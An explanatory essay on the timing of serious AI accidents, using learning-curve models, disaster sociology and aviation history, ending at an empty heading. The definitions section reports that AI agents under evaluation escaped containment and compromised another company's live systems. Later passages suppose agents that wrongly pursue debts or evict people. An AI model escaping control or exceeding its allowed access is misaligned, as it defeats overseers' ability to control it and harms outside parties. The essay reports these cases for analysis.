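# Will serious AI accidents come early or late? Immature technology, rapid growth and the comparison with aviation

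## The two arguments and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems drive cars, write and run software and advise patients, and they occasionally cause unintended harm. Many people who study them expect a serious accident eventually, but disagree about whether it will come early or late. One side compares AI with early aviation and argues that a technology is most dangerous before its safety practice matures, and that rapid growth in use makes the danger worse. The other side expects serious accidents only once AI acts on its own in many places where mistakes are expensive or deadly.

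This disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because people use "early" and "late" for different quantities.

### Incidents, accidents and exposure

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. An accident is an incident in which the harm actually happened and nobody intended it. This includes a patient being harmed because a chatbot gave the wrong dose, but not deliberate misuse such as fraud with a cloned voice.

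Other sources define these terms differently. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, defines an incident as involving actual harm and calls an event with only the potential for harm a "hazard". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) excludes from "accident" both misuse and misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developers' intent. The second exclusion is hard to apply because investigators often can't tell what a system "knew". The wider definition includes such cases as long as no person wanted the harm. It covers, for example, the July 2026 escape in which AI agents under evaluation got out of containment and compromised another company's live systems. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this escape, drawing on an OpenAI report.

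Exposure is the amount of use in which an accident could happen, such as miles driven, flights or tasks run. The accident count is the number of accidents per year, and the accident rate is the number of accidents divided by exposure. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". They point out that a raw number of incidents reflects how readily people report incidents, how widely people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that crash counts for automated driving are not risk estimates until somebody defines the exposure behind them, and that severe crashes are so rare that a statistical comparison takes hundreds of millions of miles.

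An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through software or machines without a person approving each one, though usage varies here too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI, counts a system as an agent only if it has "limited or no human oversight". *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, uses a looser definition that includes any AI system with tools that let it act, even if it waits for a person's approval at every step.

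### Four questions inside "early or late"

Suppose people run a million tasks with AI agents in the first year, and the number of tasks then quadruples every year while the accident rate halves. Suppose also that one accident in a thousand is severe.

| | Tasks run | Accident count | Accidents per million tasks | Chance of a severe accident that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 million | 100 | 100 | 10% |
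| Year 2 | 4 million | 200 | 50 | 18% |
| Year 3 | 16 million | 400 | 25 | 33% |

Each task gets safer every year, but the yearly toll still doubles. Mengesha and colleagues call this combination of growing exposure and falling harm per use "mitigating", and reserve "escalating" for cases where harm per use rises. Someone who saw only the counts in the news would surely call the trend "escalating".

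With these numbers in hand it is easier to see that "will accidents come early or late?" is at least four questions:

- When is the accident rate highest?
- When is the accident count highest?
- When does the first severe accident come?
- When does the worst one come?

In the example, the accident rate is highest in year 1, but the number of accidents is highest in year 3. The first severe accident has about a 10% chance of happening in year 1, 16% in year 2 and 24% in year 3, and there is a 50% chance that none happens in the three years. Year 3 is therefore the most likely of the three, even though each task is safest then. If severity follows the same pattern every year, each of the 700 accidents is equally likely to be the worst, so the worst has a 57% chance of happening in year 3, when 57% of the accidents occur.

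Assuming constant severity probably places the worst accident too early, because people tend to give a technology more dangerous work as they come to trust it. Trout and colleagues think the maximum severity is already rising, and contrast the invented refund policies of 2022 with the wrongful-death cases of 2025.

None of this shows that real accidents will come late. If use only doubled each year while the accident rate fell by four fifths, the yearly accident counts would be 100, 40 and 16, and the answer to all four questions would be year 1. But a high accident rate today doesn't settle the other three questions, which also depend on how fast use grows and what people connect the systems to.

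### The early-timing argument

The case for early accidents has four premises:

1. The technology is poorly understood, so it fails in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. Safety practice grows out of accidents, and a young field has not yet had enough of them to learn from.
3. Use is growing faster than safety practice.
4. Commercial pressure shortens testing.

The conclusion is that accidents are most likely in the next few years.

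Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, gave the best-known recent version of this argument in February 2026, around the time of a lecture at the Royal Society in London. In remarks to *The Guardian* quoted by Futurism, Wooldridge called AI "the classic technology scenario", a promising technology "not as rigorously tested as you would like it to be" and under unbearable commercial pressure. Wooldridge feared a disaster that, like the loss of the airship *Hindenburg*, would end public confidence in the whole technology, and gave as examples a deadly software update for self-driving cars and a bad AI decision that brings down a major company.

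Reports differ on how strong a prediction this was. The *Guardian* quotes Wooldridge as calling such a moment "a real risk", while RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) says he predicts that the rush to market will cause a failure of this kind. Neither report gives a date. Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) adds that he did not mean the talk as a critique of AI, and that he ranked learning to deploy these systems safely among the most important technological challenges.

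The technical part of Wooldridge's case is about reliability. The Royal Society's announcement, *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026), describes current systems as inconsistent and unaware of the limits of their knowledge. The News International's *Could global AI race end in ‘Hindenburg-style disaster’?* reports the same complaint in terms from logic, saying that today's AI is "neither sound nor complete". A sound method never derives a false answer, and a complete one derives every true answer. Systems that work from probabilities guarantee neither. This objection still applies after a good deal of progress in capability, since a system may solve very hard problems and still fail unpredictably on an easy one. Trout and colleagues find that accuracy has been improving across generations of models, but that consistency and predictability are improving more slowly than capability.

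Concern about AI accidents predates today's chatbots. In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Arnold and Toner (2021) sort AI failures into three kinds. In a robustness failure, the system malfunctions when it receives unfamiliar inputs. In a specification failure, it pursues the goal its designers wrote down, which differs slightly from the one they intended. In an assurance failure, people can't monitor the system well enough to notice a problem or can't step in fast enough to stop it.

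The scenarios are fictional, though most are based on real events. In one, an engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a public feed, and a power company's software mistakes it for evidence of a glut of electricity and shuts down several plants within seconds. The company adds a filter for bad data. A year later, a new version of the software responds to high prices during a heat wave by running the turbines until they fail, because its algorithm ignores wear. The company learned from the first accident, but the lesson didn't help with the second. If real AI failures are this varied, accident rates will fall more slowly than they would for a machine that keeps breaking in the same few ways.

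Barkett and colleagues give the clearest statement of the premise about safety practice. They write that norms in mature fields build up over decades, "often at the cost of prior accidents", and that this process is short or missing in an emerging technology. But their case studies, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, are a poor fit for a claim about young technologies. Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, and Barkett and colleagues themselves note that NASA "drifted inside mature procedures". They chose the cases for the quality of the records, and they accept that such cases can't show how often this kind of drift ends in disaster. The cases do support the premise about pressure, whatever the age of the technology. In the *Challenger* case, a slipping schedule gradually moved the burden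 of proof from those who wanted to launch to those who wanted to wait.

Some numbers support the claim that use is growing faster than practice. Trout and colleagues report that company spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, and that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles roughly every four months. As for practice, Mengesha and colleagues found laws specifically requiring reports of AI incidents in only three places (the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York), and all three laws are narrow. Arnold and Toner add that better versions of AI may have fewer accidents, but organisations keep old software running for decades (airlines and stock exchanges still use COBOL, a programming language from the early days of commercial computing), so some of the exposure will still come from immature versions.

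Arnold and Toner also say that competitive pressure makes severe accidents more likely, because companies, militaries and governments that fear falling behind cut corners on testing and training. But they expect AI accidents to become "far more common and destructive" as the technology enters critical systems, unless governments act. This forecast covers both the number and severity of accidents, and it points to later years rather than an early peak. Their observation that most AI in 2021 was still in lower-stakes uses, such as ranking news feeds and targeting advertisements, can also be used to support the opposing side.

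Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, gives the most explicit early date. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* that Hinton said in November 2026 that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". He meant an AI-powered attack on an energy system that takes down the power grid or the financial system for an extended period. AI might act alone or under human direction. The second case is misuse, so only part of this forecast concerns accidents. Hinton thought the world could recover and the shock would make leaders pay attention. If no person intended the harm, the event would be a warning shot, meaning an AI accident serious enough to alarm people and small enough to recover from.

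### The late-timing argument

The opposing case has three premises:

1. Serious harm needs the power to act.
2. People still approve most consequential actions.
3. High-stakes users adopt AI slowly.

On this view, AI may be as unreliable as Wooldridge fears, but it can't cause a serious accident until it is given dangerous tasks and no one is in a position to intervene.

In *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen*, an essay of June 2025, the software engineer Sean Goedecke applies the argument about the power to act to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. An agent can "go truly off the rails" because it takes actions itself, whereas a chatbot gives information or advice that a person has to act on. Goedecke therefore expects the first big disaster to involve an agent, and guesses that it could be an "AI-powered Robodebt". Robodebt was the Australian government's 2016 scheme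 for recovering welfare debts. It was badly automated and pursued masses of people for money they did not owe, which led to suicides. In the AI version, a government or company connects an agent to a debt-recovery, healthcare or landlord system, and the agent hounds people, refuses them cover or evicts them. Anthropic, which sells agents, grants in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that less oversight leaves more room for an agent to misread what its user wants.

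But advice can also kill if enough people take it. Goedecke mentions chatbots linked to users' suicides, and doubts how much people would blame the model. In one of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, millions of people use a phone app that checks skin for cancer. The app takes no action itself, but it is less accurate on dark skin, and hundreds die before health researchers notice the trend. So the premise holds best for sudden, single disasters, and looks wrong, or at least far too strong, for slow harm across a large population.

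The premise about approval has better data behind it. Anthropic examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by AI systems that customers built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the actions, and the company could not see whether some of them were only tests. The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight* describes a study by Pan and colleagues of agents used in companies. The study found similar restraint, with about 68% of the agents performing fewer than ten steps at a stretch.

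Even at 0.8%, one sample contained about 8,000 irreversible actions. Humans were involved in only 67% of tool calls on the most complex tasks, against 87% on the simplest. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%, so they had not stopped watching. *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports a survey by the software vendor JumpCloud in which the share of organisations that require human review of high-risk AI actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months. JumpCloud sells IT management tools and has a commercial interest in that finding, and its survey covered company policies rather than tool calls. Still, both sources suggest that human approval is declining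 as people get used to agents.

Human approval doesn't always work either, because a person who has learned to trust the system may add very little safety. In another scenario from Arnold and Toner, hospital dispatchers watch an AI system send ambulances from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens. They do nothing because its odd decisions have always turned out well before.

The remaining premise is that adoption will be slow. Arnold and Toner note that a few sensitive sectors may stay "walled off" for some time, and that electrifying half of American homes took from 1880, when Edison patented his light bulb, until 1925. In Anthropic's sample, nearly half of all tool calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which some 60% of business leaders admitted that they had deliberately slowed their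 use of AI because of possible errors. Goedecke also expects whoever connects AI to a high-stakes system to be careful, since it will probably be a government or a large company. But this expectation covers only the choice of a proven model that won't turn malicious, and it is in tension with the Robodebt example, in which a government was careless.

Goedecke's essay therefore only partly argues for late timing. It opens by noting that railways and airlines each ran for more than a decade before a first mass-casualty disaster, but it also describes agents as improving quickly and sets no date. The late-timing argument in general also sets no date. It ties severe accidents to autonomy in many high-stakes settings, which could arrive in 2027 as easily as in 2040. If agents move into hospitals, banks and power grids while safety practice is still limited, both sides will have been right about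 the mechanism, and the first severe accident will come early.

### Which premises evidence can settle

Several of the premises are matters of fact. Companies can count how fast use grows, what share of actions a person approves and which industries run agents, and some already do. Aviation's historical records can be used to check whether safety practice grows out of accidents. "Poorly understood" is vaguer, but it can still be tested. If it is true of these systems, those that pass their tests should keep failing in ways the tests did not predict.

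Other premises are only partly factual. Anyone with access to a company's records can check whether competition shortened its testing, but investigators can usually only argue about whether longer testing would have caught a particular failure. The premise that serious harm needs the power to act depends on what "serious" means, which data can't settle. The premise is close to true by definition if the word covers only sudden disasters, but it is probably false if the word also covers thousands of separate deaths after bad advice.

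The factual premises are hard to test mainly because data on exposure, such as the number of agent runs, are missing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, draws on public disclosures rather than agent runs, so its counts partly depend on who publishes, and it seldom includes cases where safeguards worked. It also lacks the details that the late-timing argument depends on. The tools available to the agent are unknown for all 487 records, and the sources give too little information about how much authority the agent had or whether anyone could undo the damage.

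## Theory: how learning, growth and organisations shape accident timing

Companies publish little about exposure, but we can still work out what the figures would have to be for accidents to peak early, using one formula for how the accident rate falls with experience and another for how use grows.

### A model of the yearly accident count

The yearly accident count is the accident rate times the year's use. The rate should fall as people discover where a technology fails and fix it. The usual assumption is that it falls as a power of total past use, N:

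accident rate = a × N⁻ᵇ

The constant a sets the level, and b, the learning exponent, sets how fast the rate falls as total past use grows. If b is 0, there is no learning and the rate stays the same. If b is 0.5, the rate halves each time total past use quadruples. If b is 1, the rate halves each time total past use doubles.

Now suppose that use grows exponentially at rate g, so that total past use after t years is proportional to exp(gt). Yearly use grows at the same pace, while the accident rate shrinks in proportion to exp(−bgt). Multiplying the two gives the accident count:

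yearly accidents = constant × exp((1 − b)gt)

If b is below 1, the count rises every year for as long as the growth lasts. If b is exactly 1, the count stays level, and if b is above 1, it falls from the start. So the count rises unless the rate at least halves with every doubling of total use. The speed of growth, g, affects how quickly the count rises or falls, but not which of the two it does.

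In the earlier example, where use quadrupled every year while the rate halved, b is 0.5. In the opposite case, where use doubled while the rate fell by four fifths, b is about 2.3.

### How large is the learning exponent?

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) traces the formula to aircraft factories. In 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that each time the total number of aircraft built doubled, the labour per aircraft fell by the same fraction. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) gives that fraction as 1 − 2⁻ᵇ, which is 29% when b is 0.5.

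Wright's curve is about cost, but test engineers found the same pattern in failures. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering handbook, gives the same formula for the failure rate of a machine during testing, and puts b between 0.3 and 0.6 for typical industrial tests. NIST traces the model to J. T. Duane, who noticed in 1964 that the average time between failures rose along a straight line when he plotted it against test time on logarithmic scales. In the handbook's worked example, a system fails five times in the first 389 hours and five more times over the rest of a 1,500-hour test, which gives a fitted b of 0.52. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (a 2025 paper) applies a version of this model to self-driving cars, on the assumption that engineers fix the system after each failure.

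Novikov gives a reason to expect b to be below 1. Suppose a learner meets situations at random, masters each one the first time it comes up, and fails only in situations it has never met. Some situations are common and many are rare, with the k-th most common one turning up with a probability proportional to 1/kˢ, where s is greater than 1. After N encounters, the learner has met most of the situations whose probability is above 1/N. Its chance of failure is the combined probability of the situations it has not met, which shrinks as N to the power −(1 − 1/s). So b equals 1 − 1/s, which is 0.5 when s is 2 and a third when s is 1.5. It stays below 1 however large s is, because some rare situations always remain and the learner works through them more and more slowly.

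If all situations were equally common, the failure rate would fall exponentially with experience instead. As use grew, the number of accidents would rise until total use to date roughly equalled the number of situations, then fall sharply. If use tripled every year, the number of accidents would be below 1% of its peak two years later. An early peak is therefore quite possible for a technology that does a narrow, repetitive job, but less plausible for AI agents, which people use for almost anything.

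Novikov's model leaves out generalisation, the ability to handle a new situation because it resembles an old one, which AI systems are supposed to be good at. But Novikov also generously assumes that one encounter with a situation is enough to learn how to handle it. Deep learning theorists have derived the same formula for how a language model's error falls with more training data, so generalisation may not change the shape of the curve much.

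Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) prove a similar limit for large software systems in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. The chance that any single bug survives falls exponentially with testing, but testers find the common bugs first, so rarer ones make up more and more of what remains. Measurements on IBM mainframes had shown that the failure rate of a whole system falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the amount of testing. Brady and colleagues show that this is about the best testing can do, even if programmers correct every bug they find. This rate corresponds to a b of 1, which would just keep the yearly number of accidents level while use grows.

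None of these sources gives a value of b above 1. So if the accident rate depends only on experience, the number of accidents should keep rising as long as use grows exponentially.

But the rate may not depend only on experience, because researchers also improve AI systems in the laboratory and would do so even if nobody used them. If this work cuts the rate by a further fraction c each year (measured, like g, as a continuous rate), yearly accidents are proportional to exp(((1 − b)g − c)t), and they fall if c exceeds (1 − b)g. The two effects are hard to separate in records of steady growth. When total production grows exponentially, a fall in costs that depends on experience looks the same as one that depends on time, as *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains. Wartime production is more informative because it grew so abruptly. *Technological improvement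 rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a study of military products in the Second World War in which experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to falling costs. It is unclear whether accident rates behave the same way.

The rate may also stop falling. In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, NASA engineer Harry Jones reanalysed 14 sets of failure data from tests, mostly published in military handbooks. Jones found that most showed a short burst of early failures and then a constant rate, typically 10 to 20% of the initial one. In four of the 14, reliability didn't improve, and the final failure rate was two to five times the initial one. The data sets are small, some with only seven failures. But if the accident rate of a growing technology levels off in the same way, accidents will then increase in proportion to use.

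### A worked example

Suppose use triples every year and b is 0.5. Tripling total use divides the accident rate by the square root of 3, so the rate falls by about 42% a year. Yearly accidents still grow by about 73%.

The total number of accidents so far grows with the square root of total use, so the first quarter of all tasks produced half of the accidents. An average task in that quarter was three times as dangerous as an average later one. Someone who sorts the accidents by task number will therefore conclude that they come early. But at this pace the later three quarters of tasks took only about 15 months, so someone who sorts the same accidents by date will find that half of them happened in that recent period and conclude, just as accurately, that the problem is getting worse.

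A b of 0.5 is within NIST's range. The indices of AI incidents and usage that Trout and colleagues compiled for 2023 to 2025 imply a b of about 0.55, but the incidents include misuse and there are only three yearly data points.

When use grows faster, accidents also reach any given total sooner. With b at 0.5, the cumulative number of accidents increases tenfold in about 4.2 years if use triples yearly, and in 6.6 years if use doubles. If one accident in a thousand is severe, the first severe one should arrive sooner in the faster-growing case, so the early-timing argument is right on this point.

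### When growth stops, models change and autonomy rises

Use cannot keep tripling every year. If growth stopped suddenly and yearly use stayed level, growing experience would keep lowering the accident rate per use, and rising use would no longer offset that fall. In the example, accidents would happen 31% less often after one year and 61% less often after five. So with b between 0 and 1, the accident count peaks when growth ends, and the date of the peak may depend more on the market for AI than on its safety engineering. If growth only slowed, from 200% a year to below 73%, accidents would become less frequent at first but increase again if the slower growth continued.

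New models interrupt the learning, because a new system can fail in ways the old one didn't. Brady and colleagues show that when programmers assemble software from well-tested components, the newly written code dominates its failure rate. Suppose that a new AI model comes out every year and that half of the accumulated experience still applies to it. Each release then pushes the accident rate up by 41%. While use is tripling, it takes just under four months to bring the rate back down, and accidents still grow by 73% a year, only from a higher level. Resets do more harm after growth stops. Developers then never have more than two years' worth of relevant experience, so the accident count levels off instead of declining. (A new model can also be safer than the old one from its first day, which works in the opposite direction.)

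The number of severe accidents equals the total number of accidents multiplied by the share that are severe. That share should rise as people give AI systems more autonomy and more dangerous work. The table compares two invented cases with the same total number of accidents. In the first, the share stays at one in a thousand. In the second, it starts at one in a million, because people check nearly every action that matters, and rises tenfold each year as they stop checking.

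| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 100 | 173 | 300 | 520 | 900 |
| Constant share: expected severe accidents | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Constant share: chance of at least one so far | 10% | 24% | 44% | 66% | 86% |
| Rising share: expected severe accidents | 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 9 |
| Rising share: chance of at least one so far | 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% | 42% | over 99% |

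The hazard is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant share, the hazard of a severe accident climbs from 10% in the first year to 59% in the fifth. With a rising share, it is negligible for three years, then jumps to 41% in the fourth year and nearly 100% in the fifth. Three years without a severe accident would be only weak evidence that the share is rising, since that outcome is only 1.7 times as likely with a rising share as with a constant one.

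### What each side has to assume

The accident rate is highest at the start whenever b is above 0, so the early-timing argument needs hardly any assumptions if it is about the rate. But the accident count will peak in the next few years only if use levels off soon, the rate more than halves with every doubling of use, or research keeps cutting the rate by a large fraction each year. The first condition conflicts with the argument's own premise that use is growing rapidly. However, many people who make the argument worry mainly about the first severe accident, which will come soon if a fair share of today's accidents could turn out severe.

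For accident counts, the argument for late timing depends on continued growth and a b below 1, and both look reasonable. For the first severe accident, it depends on the share of accidents that are severe being tiny today. Even if it is, the length of the delay depends on how fast that share rises. In the table's second case, the share starts a thousand times lower than in the first, yet the first severe accident still almost certainly happens within five years.

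### Normal accidents and the high-reliability reply

The formula assumes that somebody notices each failure, finds the cause and fixes it. Scholars of disasters disagree about how far organisations can do this.

The sociologist Charles Perrow investigated the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have accidents because of their structure. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) attributes this to two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in unexpected ways, and operators may get only indirect or ambiguous signals about what is happening. In a tightly coupled system, an error in one part spreads to others. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can replace a professor who can't teach. Railways are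 tightly coupled, but their parts interact in a simple order. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so small faults that are harmless separately will eventually combine to cause an accident.

Adding safety equipment doesn't necessarily help, because it adds complexity. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites two pressure gauges at Three Mile Island whose conflicting readings further confused the operators. Reorganising doesn't solve the problem either. According to Perrow, centralising control makes a system less complex but ties its parts together more tightly, and decentralising control does the reverse.

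In the model's terms, Perrow's theory implies a minimum accident rate, above zero, that experience can't reduce. Accidents are therefore inevitable, but the theory doesn't predict when they will happen. Williams and Yampolskiy cite the objection by Shrivastava and colleagues that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the expected wait is longer than the system's working life.

When Bianchi and colleagues applied the theory to AI, they judged that AI systems were complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few products fed one model's output into another. They thought a normal accident was "only a matter of time" but expected no fatal risks soon. Their conclusion is close to the late-timing argument, although people often cite the theory to show that AI disasters are unavoidable.

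Coupling has increased since then. Agents now act directly on other software and sometimes work with other agents. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model can reach thousands of companies at once. Bianchi and colleagues recommended keeping coupling loose by having a person confirm an action before the system carries it out. Users who let agents run without approval give up this safeguard.

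High-reliability theory, by contrast, starts from the observation that some organisations run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident. Williams and Yampolskiy list the traits that the organisational theorist Karl Weick found in these organisations, including putting safety first, redundancy, constant training (often in simulators) and a culture of vigilance. The organisations also get around Perrow's dilemma about control by letting staff on the spot make decisions while a strong common culture keeps their goals aligned.

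High-reliability organisations also limit learning by trial and error, a trait that matters more for timing. If they can learn from simulations and near misses, they gain much of the experience in the formula without harm, and the accident rate can already be low when real use begins. This weakens the premise, used to argue that accidents will come early, that safety practice has to grow out of accidents. It is less clear that the theory fits AI companies, which often release a system and then fix the problems users run into.

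According to Williams and Yampolskiy, Shrivastava and colleagues reconcile the two theories by considering how organisations change over time. An organisation starts out careful and well trained. As years pass without an accident, staff find quicker ways to work and drift from the written procedures. They can still manage ordinary problems, but when an emergency requires close coordination, they no longer know how to do it, and a normal accident follows. On this account, the accident comes late in the organisation's life.

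### Drift inside AI companies

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process, the normalization of deviance, in a study of the *Challenger* disaster. People gradually come to see a practice that breaks a safety norm as normal because nothing bad happens. NASA's engineers had documented erosion of the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but after each successful flight they treated it as a little more acceptable. Nobody had to be reckless for this to happen, and the managers who approved *Challenger*'s last launch believed it was safe.

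In September 2026 Barkett and colleagues applied this idea to AI companies. They describe four mechanisms behind such drift:

- **Production pressure:** competition makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- **False assurance from past success:** each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one.
- **Structural secrecy:** the division of labour keeps safety findings from the people who decide on releases.
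- **Erosion of independent oversight:** regulators come to depend on the companies they regulate. In AI, the companies largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests.

Earlier disasters typically illustrate one mechanism each, but Barkett and colleagues see all four in the leading AI companies, none of which is much more than a decade old.

The evidence that AI companies are drifting is thin, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have left leading companies and complained that products came first, and companies have revised their safety policies. But both could also happen in organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of this kind of drift in all five industries it covered, from healthcare to rail. If drift is that common, many organisations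 must drift without ever having a disaster, so finding it in an AI company would not help much in predicting when a disaster will happen.

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell drift from learning. Changes to companies' safety policies should follow new information about safety if the companies are learning, and moves by competitors if they are drifting. The policies' revision histories are public, so researchers could check this now.

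If drift is real, the rate of rare accidents rises with experience instead of falling as the learning curve assumes, because a long run without accidents leads people to relax their precautions. Frequent failures keep correcting this tendency, but a rare failure can't correct it until it happens. Twenty releases without a disaster are weak evidence of safety, since such a run would still happen one time in twenty even if the risk were as high as 14% per release.

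### Do short learning cycles help with rare failures?

Trout and colleagues are more optimistic. They estimate that AI agents pass through a full cycle of development, deployment and learning from use in about 8 months, compared with about 10 years for cars, 45 for airplanes and 50 for nuclear power plants. If safety improves once per cycle, AI could go through dozens of rounds of improvement in the time aviation needed for one. They give no derivation for these figures. They also say they are describing what is possible if insurers put in the work, "not a prediction".

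The comparison leaves out exposure, the number of opportunities for accidents. When use triples every year, it doubles every 7.6 months, which is almost exactly one learning cycle. An agent developer therefore has to roughly halve the accident rate in every cycle just to keep the yearly number of accidents level.

If a fault causes an accident once in 10 million tasks, and the system handles 30 million tasks a year, the first accident comes after four months on average, whatever the length of the learning cycle. If developers then need 8 months to correct the fault, it causes about two more accidents. If they needed 10 years, it would cause about 30. A short learning cycle therefore prevents most repeats of a rare failure but does not prevent the first accident, which may be the one that matters if it is severe.

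At the same level of use, a rarer fault, occurring once in a billion tasks, would take 33 years to appear. Developers would have replaced the system 50 times by then, and any single version would have only a 2% chance of revealing the fault. If use tripled every year, the fault would appear after a little over three years. Growth therefore uncovers rare faults much faster than a short replacement cycle does, but it uncovers them through accidents.

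Rapid replacement also makes old evidence less useful. Trout and colleagues themselves say that data about AI risks lose their value in months rather than years. They also note that agents often fail silently. An agent may seem to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results, and developers can't learn from a failure nobody notices.

Testing before release could in principle supply the missing experience. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, review two decades of debate over this question, which began with a requirement that some critical equipment in civil aircraft should fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast computers now make very long simulated tests feasible, but point out that the main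 doubt then becomes whether the simulation and the method of judging its results can be trusted. Brady and colleagues argue that a software tester's measurements give almost no information about how a program will perform for a customer who uses it differently. Developers can put an AI agent through millions of simulated tasks far more cheaply than an aircraft maker can run test flights, so this approach has more promise for AI than it had for aviation, although it works only for situations that somebody thought to simulate.

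Pooling experience has a better record with rare harm. In one example from Trout and colleagues, American anaesthetists and their insurers began to collect and analyse malpractice claims from many hospitals, and insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. A single hospital would have had too few deaths to learn much from. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the project was widely seen as a major reason, though the improvement took about two decades.

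## The accident record of aviation

Aviation has the longest and most careful accident record of any technology that people compare with AI, and both sides of the argument about timing cite it. But the measure changed over time. The record of the first years is little more than a list of pilots who died. Airline figures from the 1930s give deaths per passenger-mile, and modern figures give accidents per million flights or deaths per boarding.

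### Before the jets

In *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (October 2025), the air-safety researcher James Higgins dates the first aeroplane accident to the day of the first powered flight in December 1903, when the Wright brothers crashed on their fourth attempt. The first death followed in 1908, when Orville Wright crashed and killed his passenger, an army lieutenant named Thomas Selfridge. No one counted flights in those years, so there are impressions of the risk but no accident rate. *Miscellany* (1911), a column in a medical journal, put the risk of flying only slightly above that of motor racing and predicted that air travel would be "fairly safe" within ten years.

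The US Post Office began to fly mail in 1918, and more than 30 of its pilots died before private contractors took over the last routes in 1927. The first years were the worst, when pilots flew in open cockpits and navigated by following railway lines. By 1922 the service had flown for a year without a fatal accident.

In February 1934 President Roosevelt cancelled the contractors' airmail routes after a scandal and had the Army Air Corps fly the mail instead. The army's pilots had little practice in flying at night or on instruments, and many of their aircraft lacked the instruments. About a dozen airmen died within a few months. Aviation was 30 years old by then, but the army did not have the contractors' experience.

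Passenger airlines quickly became safer in the same decade. On US airlines, close to 30 passengers died per 100 million passenger-miles in 1930 and about 3 in 1940. But traffic grew roughly twelvefold over those years, so the yearly number of deaths did not fall.

### The Comet

BOAC, the British state airline, put the de Havilland Comet into service in May 1952 as the world's first jet airliner. Within a year, two Comets had crashed on take-off because the wing lost lift when the pilot raised the nose too far. The second crash killed 11 people. A third Comet broke up in a storm near Calcutta with 43 people on board.

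In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean near Elba, and 35 people died. BOAC grounded its Comets while engineers made dozens of changes to guard against every cause they could think of. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, and 21 people died.

Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then put a complete Comet in a water tank and pumped the cabin pressure up and down to simulate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, while the two lost aircraft had made roughly 1,300 and 900. The cause was metal fatigue. Each flight stretched the thin skin slightly, and cracks grew from the corners of openings, where the stress was much higher than the designers had calculated.

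De Havilland had tested a cabin section for fatigue, and it had survived more than 15,000 pressure cycles. But engineers had earlier pumped the same section to about twice its working pressure to check its strength. This permanently stretched the metal around the openings and made the section more resistant to cracking than the cabins passengers flew in, which had not been pumped to that pressure.

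The Comet is probably aviation's best case for the early-timing argument. The aircraft passed its tests, failed in a way the tests had not predicted, and failed again after fixes based on guesswork. But the industry learned from these failures. Fatigue works the same way in every pressurised aircraft, so other manufacturers could use what investigators at Farnborough had found. A redesigned Comet returned in 1958 and flew for decades.

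### Rates and yearly deaths in the jet age

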